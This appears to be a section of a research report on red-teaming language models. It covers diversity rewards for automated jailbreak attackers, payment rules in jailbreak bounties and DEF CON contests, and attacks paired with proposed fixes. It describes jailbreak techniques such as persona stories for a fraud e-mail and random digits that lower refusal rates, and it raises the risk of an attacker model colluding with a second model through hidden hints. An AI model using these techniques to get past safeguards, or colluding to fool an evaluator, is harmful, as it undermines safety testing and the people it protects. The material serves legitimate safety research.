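Paraphrases of an attack have similar embeddings, but embeddings depend more on an attack's subject than on its method. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, changing the strategy while keeping the goal lowered the average similarity by 0.07, and changing the goal while keeping the strategy lowered it by 0.37. An attacker free to choose its own goals could therefore collect the bonus by reusing the teacher story for a bank e-mail, then a tax refund, then a missing parcel.

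CoFiBreak tries to reward changes of method with two kinds of bonus. The first uses a judge model to label the strategies in each attack and favors those that are rare in the group. For an attack with a single strategy, the bonus is −log *p*, where *p* is that strategy's average share among the effective attacks in the group. In the fraud example, the teacher story has a share of 0.75 and earns 0.29, while the novelist story has a share of 0.25 and earns 1.39. An attacker could still earn this bonus with attacks that have different strategy labels but the same persona and format. The second kind therefore removes information about the goal from each attack's embedding and rewards distance from the most similar attacks in the group and in earlier training.

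Together, these rewards produced more varied attacks without making them less successful. On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, the CoFiBreak attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 98.8% of goals against the model it had trained on. SEMA, a similar attacker trained without a diversity bonus, reached 97.1% with less than half of CoFiBreak's diversity score. Against Claude Opus 4.6, which neither attacker had trained on, CoFiBreak succeeded on 71.0% of goals and SEMA on 24.4%. But SEMA did better against GPT-5-mini, with 26.9% to CoFiBreak's 20.0%, so more varied attacks don't always transfer better. Roughly doubling the standard weight on diversity also cut success within five attempts from 93.3% to 73.3% of the 30 test goals.

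*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026) reports that the same diversity term helped in one experiment and failed in another. The researchers first collected attacks from the untrained model, then rewarded the attacker for producing different ones. In one experiment, an attacker trained against the open model Qwen3-8B became slightly less successful on its training goals but more successful on other goals, and its attacks were more varied than the untrained model's. In the other, which targeted Gemma-3-12B, the researchers added the term to the settings that had worked best without it. Training collapsed, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on its training goals.

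The researchers could not explain the collapse. They gave success and diversity equal weight and lacked the computing power to try other weightings, so a smaller diversity bonus might have worked. The design also compares each attack with a fixed collection from the untrained model, not with the attacker's other recent attacks, so an attacker could in principle earn the bonus every time by repeating a single attack unlike anything in the collection.

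Variety can also come from the attacker's instructions. The training set in the NVIDIA experiments had 36,220 prompts, each with a specific version of the goal and a way to disguise it, such as posing as a researcher. Even without a bonus, the successful attacks of the best trained models were only slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Tava's prompts suggested no strategies, which may be one reason diversity fell much further in those runs, although the two studies measured it differently.

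### Matching a distribution instead of maximizing

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, replace the aim of earning as much reward as possible. The attacker instead learns to write each attack *x* with a probability proportional to its reward:

*π*(*x*) = *R*(*x*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. Suppose only three attacks exist, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. A maximizing attacker would use the first every time. A GFlowNet would use them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time, so the weaker ones would stay in the mix.

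Nobody can calculate *Z* for language, because there are far too many possible messages. Earlier GFlowNet attackers learned an estimate of it during training, which tended to make training unstable. Kwon and colleagues avoid the estimate by comparing attacks in pairs and minimizing

[log(*π*(*x*₁) / *π*(*x*₂)) − log(*R*(*x*₁) / *R*(*x*₂))]².

*Z* cancels out because it is the same for both attacks. If one attack has twice the reward of another, this error is zero when the attacker writes the first twice as often as the second. The researchers ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be only noise in the judge's scores.

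Researchers compared several attackers by having each write 1,024 attacks on the same small model. They grouped similar attacks and counted each group of successful ones as one distinct attack.

| Training method | Attacks that succeeded | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing reward (PPO) | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 36.8% | 4 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| GFlowNet with paired comparisons | 92.6% | 134 |

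PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, had about the same attack success rate as either GFlowNet, but it found only three distinct attacks, compared with 134 for the paired version. A developer who trained on PPO's attacks would have many examples of very few kinds of attack. The novelty bonus didn't help here, and it cut the success rate by more than half. The last row includes the fluency check as well as the paired comparisons, so the new formula doesn't account for all of the improvement. With the same check, the earlier training formula found 67 distinct attacks.

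A bad judge does more harm to a GFlowNet, which writes attacks in proportion to their reward, than to an attacker that maximizes reward, because there are so many meaningless strings. Suppose 1,000 good attacks each have a reward of 0.9 and a million meaningless strings each have a reward of 0.2. The rewards total 900 for the good attacks and 200,000 for the nonsense, so a perfect GFlowNet would write a good attack less than half a percent of the time. A maximizing attacker could ignore the nonsense once it had found a good attack, but a GFlowNet has to reproduce every error in the judge's scores, so it depends more on a fluency check.

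### Searching for the best attack of each kind

Quality-diversity search sorts attacks into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. Wang and colleagues use 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations and non-violent crimes, for one side of the grid and attack styles, such as role play and slang, for the other. The search picks an attack from the grid, varies it, and tests the result. A new attack enters the grid if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the attack already there. The quality of the whole collection is

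Σ over cells *b* of max *r*(*x*) for *x* in *b*.

A tenth version of the teacher story raises this total only if it scores higher than the other nine, but even a mediocre attack raises it by filling an empty cell. Rainbow Teaming, a well-known method of this kind, uses an existing language model to rewrite the attacks, without training it. Wang and colleagues also train several specialized attackers, rewarding them for producing the kind of attack requested. They report a total about 26% higher than the best earlier methods and about 28% better coverage of the grid. Some advantage is to be expected, since they trained their attackers to fill the same grid they used for the comparison.

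Someone must define the grid before the search begins, so a kind of attack that nobody listed has no cell of its own. Attackers can also exploit the labels. If a classifier decides which style an attack belongs to, adding a few words of slang to the teacher story might fill the slang cell without revealing a new weakness. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, Rainbow Teaming succeeded with 66% of its attacks but found only 33 distinct ones, compared with 134 for their own method. They attribute this limit partly to Rainbow Teaming's fixed styles and topics.

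The strategy labels in CoFiBreak have the same weakness. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list can't include new strategies as they emerge. But they also tested the attacker with a separate list of 397 finer strategies that played no part in its reward. For the same number of successful attacks, it used 1.6 to 2 times as many of these strategies as SEMA, which suggests that it had learned more than how to satisfy the labels used in its reward.

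### Paying for regret

Every reward described so far is higher when the defender does worse, even if no defender could have done better. Suppose an AI agent, the defender, has to find the amount of a customer's refund in a file that doesn't exist, and the judge gives credit only for the right amount. The agent scores 0 and learns nothing useful. In a zero-sum game, where the attacker's reward is 1 minus the defender's score, the attacker gets 1, the highest possible reward. An attacker trained this way has a strong incentive to produce impossible tasks.

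Regret removes that incentive. It is the gap between the best result that could have been reached on a task and the result the defender reached:

regret = best reachable score − defender's score.

A regret attacker gets no reward on the impossible task, because the defender's score and the best reachable score are both 0. It also gets none on very easy tasks, because the defender already does as well as anyone could. If the defender scores 0.2 on a task where 0.9 was reachable, the regret attacker's reward is 0.7, while a zero-sum attacker's is 0.8. The regret attacker's reward is highest on tasks that can be done well but that the defender does badly, which are also the most useful tasks for training.

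The best reachable score is usually unknown. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to estimate it, called PAIRED, which trains three models. One builds tasks, and the other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The protagonist is the model the researchers want to improve. The builder earns the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. The antagonist also tries to increase this difference, so it tries to show that the builder's tasks can be solved.

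The researchers tested PAIRED with simulated agents in settings such as mazes. Builders rewarded simply for making the agent fail often produced unsolvable mazes. PAIRED's builder had to leave a route that the antagonist could find, and it made harder mazes as the protagonist improved. The protagonist did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with the other methods. In theory, if the three models reach a point where none can gain by changing its behavior alone, the protagonist's largest possible regret is as small as it can be.

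The best reachable result is harder to estimate for a language model than in a maze, where a program can calculate the shortest route and compare the antagonist's route with it. Nobody can calculate the best possible answer to the fraud teacher, so the estimate would have to come from another model's answers and a judge's opinion of them.

For plainly harmful requests, the best reachable score is easy to estimate, because the defender can always refuse and a refusal scores 1. The estimate adds little, though, since regret is then 1 minus the defender's score, which is what the zero-sum attacker earns. Regret makes a difference when the defender also has to be useful, as with an agent's tasks or an ambiguous request. For example, if a faulty judge marks both helping and refusing the fraud teacher as failures, the zero-sum attacker earns 1 for finding the contradiction and the regret attacker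 earns 0.

The choice of second model also matters. A copy of the defender probably has the same blind spots. If both score 0.2 where 0.9 was reachable, the estimated regret is 0, and the attacker gets no reward for finding a real weakness. A much larger model would reveal more of these weaknesses, but it would also solve problems that the defender is too small to solve, so the attacker could earn high rewards by posing difficult mathematics.

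Another problem is that giving the second model several attempts and keeping its best score can inflate the estimated regret. Suppose a task asks for a guess at the result of a coin toss. No strategy can average more than 0.5, but the best of eight guesses will almost certainly score 1. The estimated regret would be about 0.5 even though the defender had done nothing wrong, so an attacker could earn steady rewards by setting tasks that depend on chance. Judging errors have a similar effect, since each extra attempt is another chance for a bad answer to pass. Comparing average scores avoids this bias but can miss solutions that the second model finds only occasionally.

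The attacker and the second model could also learn to collude, since both are rewarded when the second model succeeds and the defender fails. An attacker that writes in ordinary language could put a hint in its message that only the second model has learned to recognize. The task would then look solvable, and the attacker would be credited with regret even though the defender had no way to interpret the hint. Training the second model separately would make this less likely, but that model would no longer adapt to the attacker's tasks. A person could write reference answers instead, but only for a small fraction of the 1,536 attacks that Tava's attacker produced in each iteration.

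## How human attackers are paid

Human attackers also repeat attacks that earn them money. In August 2024, Generative Red Team 2, a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference, began paying $50 for single prompts that made a language model misbehave. By the end of the first day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them.

Software bounties, such as the one curl ended, have had trouble with junk reports, but they can treat each bug as a separate item. Failures in a model's behavior are harder to count, since its answers vary at random and a hundred wordings may exploit the same weakness. OpenAI left such failures out of its bug bounty in 2023 because they weren't "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (The Record, *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*). Its software bounty now pays up to $172,000 for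 one finding, with a bonus for high-quality reports (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for some model failures, but they define them narrowly.

### Hours, successes and races

Hourly pay suits slow, systematic searches because testers are paid even if they find nothing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on an improved version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations with Claude for dangerous content. In 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works across many harmful questions. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, this would have cost more than $85,000, mostly for failed attempts, which are the evidence that the filters work. But a tester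 earns the same for retyping old attacks as for inventing new ones, so someone has to supervise the work.

Paying for each successful attack removes the need for supervision but makes repetition profitable. *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, by AI Village, the group that ran the DEF CON event, notes that a model that behaves properly 99% of the time will fail once in 100 guesses on average. If each guess takes 30 seconds, a $50 bounty is worth $60 an hour to someone guessing at random. Someone who has found a wording that works half the time can earn $3,000 an hour by submitting variations of it, and so has no financial reason to look for a second weakness.

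Paying only for the first success removes the reward for submitting copies. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first team to succeed with several prompts. But the finder of a second, unrelated jailbreak might also get nothing, even though it would need its own repair. The odds also discourage people from entering. If 100 equally skilled participants compete for $25,000 and one of them is certain to win, each earns $250 on average, or $6.25 an hour for a 40-hour week.

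### A bounty for changing the documentation

Generative Red Team 2 tried to reward findings that taught the developer something. It paid bounties for reports that led to a change in the target system's model card, according to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*. The model card documented what the system was for and how often it should refuse harmful requests. The system combined OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with WildGuard, a second model that screens out harmful requests and answers.

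Each report had to make a statistical argument. Under AI Village's *Rubric*, the judges asked whether the report contradicted the model card, whether published tests already covered the behavior, and whether the data supported the claim. Participants eventually needed at least 20 different prompts. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests would, by chance, answer six or more out of 20 only about 1% of the time. This assumes that the participant didn't select prompts that had already worked. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide the refusals.

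One participant, the security engineer Dustin Farley, says in *Generative Red Team 2 Review* that he earned $2,350: two bounties of $500, seven of $50, and a $1,000 prize for his work as a whole. He found that scattering random digits through a request made OLMo more likely to answer it. He tested 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted a report. The judges asked for more data and, after further revisions, added a warning to the model card that such noise could lower the refusal rate from 90% to between 66% and 72%.

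The prize for the best single report went to a finding that needed no jailbreak. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how its author asked OLMo for help with nonexistent laws, including a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", which OLMo readily summarized. The first version of the winning report had eight prompts, and the judges asked for 20. They then changed the model card to warn that the model might give professional advice by accident and couldn't replace a qualified professional.

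The judges came from the Allen Institute, which made OLMo, and the UL Research Institutes, which worked on its safety program. Participants could appeal to the event's organizers, which mattered because a developer that pays only when it agrees to change something can save money by refusing.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 reports and received $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The paper doesn't give the number accepted, but the judges can't have accepted more than 130 reports. Farley's two larger bounties came to $1,000, and the remaining $6,400 would cover 128 more at $50 each. The true number is probably much lower, because the judges sent most reports back at the first review. It was more than 20, since they paid at least that many bounties when they reconsidered the first day's reports.

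The event was an easier test of this payment rule than a company's own program would be. The organizers had deliberately given the model card few details and unachievable claims, so there was plenty to correct, whereas a company could make its documentation too vague to contradict. During the event, the judges discovered that WildGuard was set up more permissively than they had expected. When it detected a problem, it prompted OLMo to try again with instructions to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Some attacks therefore succeeded because of this setup. A new warning in the model card helps careful users but doesn't stop a fraudster, although McGregor and colleagues expect the reports to improve later versions of both models.

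### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI offer their largest model-safety bounties for universal jailbreaks that reveal dangerous biological information. The table compares the March terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) with the terms OpenAI (2026) announced in July.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The filters on its most advanced model | GPT-5.6 |
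| Success | A new technique that gets detailed answers across a set of harmful biology questions | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge |
| Highest payment | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Lesser successes | A sliding scale for detail and accuracy | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |

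OpenAI's earlier rounds defined success more exactly. A single prompt had to get answers to every question from a new chat without setting off the moderation system. There were ten questions for GPT-5 and five in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). If a prompt had an independent 60% chance of working on each question, it would work on all five questions 7.8% of the time and on all ten 0.6% of the time. Results on questions about the same subject are not independent, so the real difference is probably smaller, but a company can still make its model look safer by adding questions.

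When one attack must work on many questions, participants have little reason to submit rewordings, because a wording that fails on one question earns less or nothing. The requirement also directs effort toward the attacks that Anthropic considers most likely to enable real harm. But a participant can spend weeks on an attack that works on four of five questions and be paid only if the company chooses to pay.

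Application requirements keep dangerous questions away from strangers, but they also exclude some able attackers. OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience, and for GPT-5 it invited people with a background in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Farley was relatively new to AI and might not have qualified as an AI red-teamer, though his security work could have helped. Anthropic forbids participants from publishing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them, and may use everything they submit to develop its models.

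Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised their prizes. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an early round and $25,000 in a 2025 round, while OpenAI doubled its reward from $25,000 in July. The increases could mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find or that the companies value them more. Neither company's current terms disclose how much it has paid out.

### A competition with 300,000 chats

Anthropic published the payouts from a February 2025 public contest in which participants tried to bypass the filters on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet across eight levels of questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000. One had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline universal jailbreak, and two passed all eight levels with several separate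 jailbreaks.

That works out at about 18 cents per interaction, which is very low because most participants earned nothing. But the total number of interactions is a poor measure of how many different attacks they tried. A contest can discourage duplicates by stating in advance how much it will pay for them. Anthropic's current bounty pays only for novel jailbreaks, and OpenAI's earlier rounds paid the full prize only for the first jailbreak.

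A count of successes can reveal little when many people attempt the same task. An earlier DEF CON event, in 2023, set 21 fixed challenges, such as getting a model to disclose a hidden credit card number. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* counts 2,244 users, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. Friedler, Singh and colleagues, in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, report that models disclosed the card number in more than a thousand submissions. Their figures conflict with the first count, implying over 21,000 submissions in total, so the exact numbers are doubtful. By either count, in a large share of the successes a model disclosed the same card number.

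### Two hundred rewordings and one new flaw

Suppose two people each spend ten hours attacking the company's chatbot. The first uses the story about teaching pensioners to get the fake bank e-mail, then submits 200 rewordings of the story, all successful. The second discovers that scattered digits also produce the e-mail and submits one example. The table uses invented hourly and per-attack rates and prizes similar to those offered by OpenAI and at DEF CON.

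| Payment rule | 200 rewordings | One new attack |
|---|---|---|
| $50 an hour | $500 | $500 |
| $50 per successful attack | $10,000 | $50 |
| $25,000 for the first success only | $25,000 if first, otherwise nothing | $25,000 if first, otherwise nothing |
| $25,000 for one attack that works on ten questions | Nothing, unless one wording works on all ten | Nothing, unless the digits work on all ten |
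| $500 for a finding that changes the documentation | $500 at most | Nothing until there is more evidence |

Paying per success gives the first person 200 times as much for what is probably a single weakness. If the company instead paid $50 per distinct flaw, each person would receive $50, but someone would have to decide which attacks exploit the same flaw. One test is whether a single repair stops them all. Contests that score repairs can check this directly. The repair has to be narrow, because a chatbot that refused everything would make every attack look like the same flaw.

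The second person has the better chance of winning the prize for ten questions if she develops her attack further. Her attack uses scattered digits, which have nothing to do with fraud. Farley found that scattered digits worked in every category of harm he tried, while a story about pensioners is unlikely to get an answer about biology. She would need to test the digits on the other questions to find out whether they work there too.

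If the payment is for a change, the 200 rewordings count as evidence for one report instead of as separate claims. They would still be weak evidence, because they all ask for the same e-mail and the DEF CON judges wanted more varied prompts. Under the DEF CON rules, the second person's single example would have earned $50 on the first day and nothing on the second, after the judges excluded jailbreaks from the lower tier. With 20 varied prompts, she might earn $500. This seems the fairest result of the five, but it depends on judges who will tell her what is missing, as they told Farley. It also takes far more of the judges' time than counting successes, since they have to assess each report, which McGregor and colleagues compare to a small peer review.

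### Common failures that earn nothing

Large prizes for dramatic failures don't reward people for reporting ordinary ones. If the chatbot gives wrong advice about bank charges in one conversation out of 200, it misleads people in 5,000 of every million conversations, but neither company's jailbreak bounty would pay someone for finding this. Neither bounty would have paid for the report on OLMo's legal advice either. Fixed challenges have a similar problem. Friedler and colleagues argue that the 2023 event could not find "unknown unknowns" because the organizers had already chosen which failures to look for.

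The organizers of the 2024 event added the $50 tier partly so that newcomers could earn something before they learned to build a statistical case. McGregor and colleagues believe that Farley wouldn't have kept going to win his larger bounties without the small ones, or without the later, stricter rule on jailbreaks. They recommend that companies reward single examples but set limits, so that nobody can collect $50 for every variation.

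Anthropic and OpenAI also offer smaller payments, but mainly for weaker versions of the same dramatic attack. A draft scale that Anthropic published in 2026 goes somewhat further in recognizing minor jailbreaks. It grades cybersecurity jailbreaks from informational to critical, based on how much they help an attacker, how widely they work, and how easy they are to find and use. However, it sets no payments and doesn't cover faults such as bad financial advice.

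Common failures may not need a bounty. A random sample of 600 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case of the wrong advice about bank charges. Reading them at two minutes each would take 20 hours and cost $1,000 at $50 an hour. The reader would need to know enough about bank charges to notice the mistake.

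## Requiring attackers to propose a fix

A bounty pays people to show that a model fails, but the developer still has to work out what to do about the failure. A constructive attack includes a proposed repair. The repair has no standard name. Contest organizers call it a fix or patch, Anthropic calls it a candidate patch, and researchers who train chatbots call it a safe or preferred response. The proposals also vary in strength, as the fake bank e-mail example shows.

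| Grade | What the attacker adds | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer | A reply that explains the warning signs of a fake e-mail without writing a usable one | A better reply to this prompt exists |
| Suggested change | A new line for the chatbot's instructions, such as "Never write a ready-to-send message in a bank's name" | The attacker has a theory of what went wrong |
| Tested change | The same line, with attack success rates and refusals of harmless requests before and after | The change works, at least on those tests |

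A better answer is quick to write and useful as a training example, but it doesn't include a way to make the chatbot give that answer. A suggested change to the system is one way to do that, though it may not work. Testing the change requires control over the system, and outsiders can't edit the standing instructions of a commercial chatbot. They can therefore usually offer a tested change only for an open model or with the developer's help.

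### Using fixes to count bugs

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a programming contest that used repairs to count the separate bugs in a set of reports. Teams first wrote a program to a specification, such as a secure log for an art gallery's alarm system. Other teams then read the code and submitted test cases that made it fail, up to a fixed number per program. Finally, the builders repaired their programs. If one repair fixed several failing tests, the organizers counted those tests as one bug.

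The builders lost points for each separate bug, so they had good reason to look for overlap between bugs, but also to rewrite much of the program and call it a single fix. The organizers therefore accepted a fix only if it corrected one conceptual flaw, which usually took them a minute or two to confirm.

In the spring 2015 contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases. A reference program automatically rejected 15,314 of them. The builders wrote 375 fixes, which covered 2,252 of the remaining 9,482 tests, or about six tests per fix. The organizers rejected only 30 fixes. No fix covered the other 7,230 tests. Some teams with no chance of a prize skipped the repairs, so the method identified duplicates only where a team had written a fix.

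The scoring also discouraged attackers from reporting obvious flaws. An ordinary bug was worth *M*/2 points and a security flaw 2*M*, but teams that found the same flaw split the points. Four teams that reported the same security flaw therefore got *M*/2 each, the same as one team got for an ordinary bug that no other team reported. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019), a longer account with data from a further contest, adds that a team earned no extra points for reporting the same flaw more than once.

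The builders wrote all the fixes, so the contest didn't test whether attackers can fix the faults they find. It does support the narrower claim that a fix can show that several reports describe the same fault.

### Points for patches in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked for both halves of the work in its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. Of 42 entrants, seven reached the final in 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours on projects in which the organizers had hidden flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyze the rules and results. A system's score on each project was

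*A* · (discoveries + patches + assessments + bundles).

An input that triggered a flaw counted as a discovery and earned up to 2 points. A working patch earned up to 6 because it saves a developer more time. Systems could also earn up to 1 point by assessing whether an outside warning about a flaw was correct. All three rewards shrank steadily to half their value by the deadline. Systems could also submit bundles, which linked findings about the same flaw. A bundle could add up to 7 points, or subtract up to 7 if the link was wrong.

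The multiplier *A* penalized careless submissions. If *r* is the share of a system's submissions on a project that were correct, the reported penalties fit

*A* = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴.

A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), which describes the fourth-placed system, prints the last term as (1 − *r*)/4, but a system that was right half the time would then lose 12.5%, not the 6% above.

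The table's figures come from *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report. The points in the middle columns don't include the accuracy penalty, and the final score also includes the assessments.

| Team | Flaws found | Discovery points | Patch points | Bundle points | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 79.7 | 171.1 | 136.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 52.5 | 101.2 | 65.3 | 219.4 |
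| Theori | 34 | 58.1 | 110.3 | 53.6 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 54.8 | 77.6 | 28.3 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 70.4 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 9.6 |

42-b3yond-6ug found only two fewer flaws than the winner but finished sixth, with very few points for patches. The team attributes most of its missing patch points to a bug in how its system submitted patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to crashes and other instability, so the ranking is weak evidence of who was best at writing patches. Accuracy did decide second place, since Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits without its penalty of 16.3 points.

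In the semifinal, a patch counted only if the same system had also proved that the flaw existed. The organizers dropped this requirement for the final because it put systems that were good at patching but weak at discovery at a disadvantage. In the final, they tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams, so a patch that merely blocked its author's own input could fail if another team had triggered the same flaw differently. People also assessed the patches by hand after the competition.

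Systems lost points for sending several patches for one flaw, so four of them calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop every crash they had found. Discoveries alone can be badly misleading. After Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory, the system's only output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

### Candidate patches in real projects

Anthropic includes a candidate patch in its reports to software maintainers if it has the source code and its tools produce one. It labels the patch to show where it came from and offers to help turn it into a finished fix. It does not require a patch to send a report.

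The Firefox project shows why Anthropic might not want a stricter rule. As Ben Asher and colleagues recount, the first report to Mozilla included a patch that Claude had written and people had checked. By the time they had validated and submitted that flaw, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without validating each finding, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla evidently preferred receiving some false alarms to waiting for a complete package. Volunteers without a paid security team might choose differently.

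Mozilla's engineers still found the patches useful, listing them with small test cases and detailed demonstrations as three things that helped them trust the reports. They wrote their own patches for the flaws, so a proposed fix can be valuable as an explanation even if nobody installs it.

Ben Asher and colleagues recommend that any system that writes patches check at least that the original flaw can no longer be exploited and that the program still does its job. They warn that a patch that passes both checks may still not be ready to use. A fix to a chatbot needs the same two checks, but the second is harder to test because the chatbot must still answer an honest user who teaches about fraud.

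### Better answers for AI models

A software patch may be a few readable lines, but a chatbot's faults are spread across billions of numbers, so its developer usually repairs them by training it on examples. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues adapted the programming contest to a model that flags offensive messages. Online workers wrote offensive messages that the model classified as safe, the researchers retrained the model on them, and workers then attacked the new version. The workers contributed only the correct label for each message to the repair, which is the weakest grade of constructive attack.

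Several human red-teamers interviewed by Ren and colleagues said they suggest repairs as part of their daily work. One simulates attacks, writes a report, and sends "issues and improvement suggestions" to the relevant departments. Another helps identify where and how to fix the problems. They were describing how they usually combine attack and defense, not a rule that rejects reports without a fix.

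*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Amazon, automates the pairing of attacks with better answers. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores its replies. If the reward model gives a harmful reply a high score, training will make the chatbot more likely to produce similar ones. *ARES* looks for prompts on which the chatbot, the reward model or both fail.

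Their attacker combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into one request. For example, a forensics expert asks for help making a convincing fake video to show a jury. The attacker also writes a harmful reply and a safe one. The repair then has two steps:

1. The reward model trains on its mistakes until it scores the safe replies above the harmful ones.
2. The chatbot trains on the prompts that defeated it, with the repaired reward model scoring its new replies.

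The order matters because a faulty reward model would train the chatbot to behave wrongly. Both steps also include ordinary requests and harmless requests that sound alarming.

On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, this training raised the share of safe replies from 75% to 95%. A comparison model reached 88% after training on 10,800 general safety examples, while ARES used only 4,000 examples of its own. On another test, the chatbot wrongly refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 7%. It would have refused 19% if its training had not included harmless requests that sound alarming.

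Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired chatbot with ARES again, and the attack success rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The public benchmarks are better evidence, because the ARES attacker draws on the same list of topics, personas and tactics each time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't designed to stop attacks such as GCG, which uses odd strings of text.

It isn't clear how much the safe replies contributed. In one comparison, the researchers trained the chatbot on attacks from four systems but left the reward model unrepaired. The chatbot responded safely 86% of the time on HarmBench after training on ARES's attacks, and between 81% and 83% of the time after training on the other three sets. The safe replies seem to have played no part in this test, so ARES's advantage must come from the attacks themselves. The full method reached 95%, which suggests that repairing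 the reward model helped too, though the full method also used more examples.

Another approach pays the attacker for the repair itself. The attacker acts as a critic, the defender revises its answer, and the critic's reward is

score of the revised answer − score of the first answer.

A critic can be rewarded for how much its feedback improves a chatbot's reply. If the chatbot's fake e-mail scores 0.2 and its revised reply scores 0.9, the critic earns 0.7. A complaint earns nothing unless it leads to a better reply. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic of computer code this way, rewarding feedback that helps another model correct its program. Code suits the method because tests can show whether the corrected program works. In the e-mail example, a judge has to score both replies, and a judge that overvalues caution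 would teach the critic to recommend refusing everything.

Like regret, this reward is zero for an impossible task. But it is also zero for a real fault that the defender can't correct after reading the criticism, even if the developer could correct it through training.

### Automated researchers that write the fixes

Finding faults and fixing them can also be separate jobs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults that other people had already found and measured. These included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and obeying hostile instructions hidden in data.

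Five copies of the model worked on each fault. Each copy read earlier research, wrote a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public tests. For each test, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

If the small model had been safe 60% of the time and was now safe 80% of the time, the method had closed half the gap. The program combined the scores from the tests with a geometric mean. With two tests, a method that closed 64% of one gap and 25% of the other would score √(0.64 × 0.25), or 40%. A method scored zero if it failed to improve the result on even one test, so fixing a single kind of attack was not enough. The jailbreak tests included attacks that added strings of text, used role play or reworded the request.

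The fixes held up on unseen tests. Each fault had a held-out test that the automated researchers never saw or heard about, and the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool that tries to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation. The repaired models did better on almost every fault, as did larger models trained with the same methods. Petri is the cleaner test of these methods because Chen and colleagues had used the held-out results to choose which methods to test with it.

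When the automated researchers optimized for only one public test, their fixes didn't carry over to others. This is the most direct evidence here that a proposed fix can overfit. One possible remedy is to require improvement on several different attacks at once.

But beating an untrained model is a fairly weak test. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues checked for side effects only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so a fix for jailbreaks could have passed while making a model refuse more harmless requests. In later runs on larger models, they did reject methods that increased over-refusal. The experiments also leave out faults that nobody knows how to measure yet, where red teams would be most useful.

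### Four reasons to demand a fix, and the objections

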